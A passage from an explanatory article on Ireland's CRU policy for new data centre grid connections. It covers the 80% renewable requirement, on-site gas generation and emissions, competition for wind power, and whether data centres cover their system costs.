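In return, sites that comply are exempt from mandatory demand curtailment. They can still lose power in a severe crisis, when network companies may have to cut off any type of customer, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

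The renewable power must come from new or fully rebuilt projects in the Republic of Ireland that haven't received state support. A data center has six years from the day it is switched on to meet the 80% target, and it must show a credible plan when it applies. The CRU has also ended the broad regional approach that kept most new projects out of Dublin. Network companies must now consider each site's location and can still refuse a connection where the local grid is full.

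The CRU's policy applies only to new applications. Data centers that signed contracts before the 2021 limits can keep growing without building any generation or renewables, and they account for nearly all the growth that EirGrid forecasts to 2034. The policy may keep later projects from making Ireland's position worse, but it will barely change the 24% that Ember expects in 2030.

It is also unclear how many companies will accept the terms. Their generators can compete for capacity payments, which reward plants for being available when demand peaks, but only through one-year contracts. Philip Lee warns that lenders may want more certainty. Each project will need planning consent for the data center, the generator and the wind or solar farms, and appeals and court challenges often cause long delays in Ireland.

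### Investment and gas

Industry groups welcomed the policy. Digital Infrastructure Ireland, which represents data center companies, hoped it would end a "four-year de facto moratorium", according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*. Wind Energy Ireland liked the certainty the policy gives companies that want to sell renewable power. In January 2026 the government followed with a plan for green energy parks, which would put the heaviest electricity users next to renewable supplies in different parts of the country.

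The Irish Times' *The data centre dilemma* (2026) presents the investment case for allowing more data centers, which is that a complete halt would make international investors doubt whether Ireland can support AI and other digital business. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but the CRU has not imposed one. The Netherlands confines the largest new data centers to a few sites in the north, and Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 before reopening to only the most efficient. Ireland's rules are more open than either country's, though they require developers to build much more.

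Critics object that the policy will raise gas use. According to ESRI's presentation, data centers can rely on fossil fuels for the whole six years. A 100 MW site running at 70% uses 613 GWh a year. If gas plants emitting 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh supplied all of it, the site would add about 1.5 million tons over six years. Wind farms supply part of Ireland's grid power, so the actual figure would be lower unless the new data centers use more electricity than the wind farms can spare.

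The size rule also favors gas, because 111 MW of gas plant will usually be cheaper than 250 MW of batteries. A gas plant that runs only when power is short emits little, but its high cost gives the developer a reason to sell as much power from it as the market will buy.

Even after six years, data centers have to meet the 80% requirement only as an annual average. A data center can buy surplus wind power in a stormy week and run on gas through a calm one. It may meet the rule for the year and still get almost all its power from fossil fuels on a still January evening, when Ireland is most likely to run short of electricity.

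Hannah Daly, a professor at University College Cork, raised a broader objection in *Data centres and the carbon budgets* (2024), before the CRU settled its policy. She argues that new renewable power should first replace fossil fuels in transport, heating and industry. If data centers take it instead, Ireland can build wind farms for years without cutting its emissions much.

The amount of wind power required supports Daly's concern. A 100 MW site would need about 190 MW of onshore wind to meet the 80% rule, if turbines average 30% of their rated output. At that ratio, 5.8 GW of new data centers would need nearly 11 GW, more than the 9 GW of onshore wind that Ireland aims to have for the whole country by 2030. Data centers could plausibly pay for the first few wind farms that nobody else would have built, but they will compete with other buyers for the same planning consents, turbines and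 grid connections.

Some critics also wanted the CRU to cap data centers' emissions, citing Ireland's climate law and a High Court judgment on it. The CRU replied that it has no legal power to set such caps through its connection policy, and adopted the renewable requirement instead. Irish policy on gas is still stricter than Texas's. The Irish government opposes data centers that stay off the grid and run mainly on their own fossil fuel plants, the kind many Texas developers plan to build.

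### Do data centers cover their costs?

The economist Muireann Lynch (2026), in *Do data centres pay their own way?*, has no doubt that data centers impose massive costs on the power system, but she sees no straightforward answer to whether they pay enough to cover those costs. The answer depends largely on how Ireland divides the cost of power lines and power plants.

The CRU's rules limit some of the financial benefits of onsite generation and allow others. A large new site will pay network charges on all the energy it uses, because its generator has a separate meter. A site below 10 MVA can avoid some of those charges by using its own generator behind the meter. Large sites' generators may also earn capacity payments, which electricity customers fund. In exchange, customers get a power plant that is available at the peak, but the data center needed that plant to connect, so customers may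 be paying for something the developer would have built anyway.

Lynch calls the question of whether data centers are linked to the rest of Ireland's technology sector the "elephant in the room." If Google and Microsoft would keep their Dublin offices even with their servers abroad, the jobs and taxes from those offices are no reason to build more data centers. But if the offices would shrink without the servers, a comparison of electricity costs and charges leaves out much of what Ireland gains.
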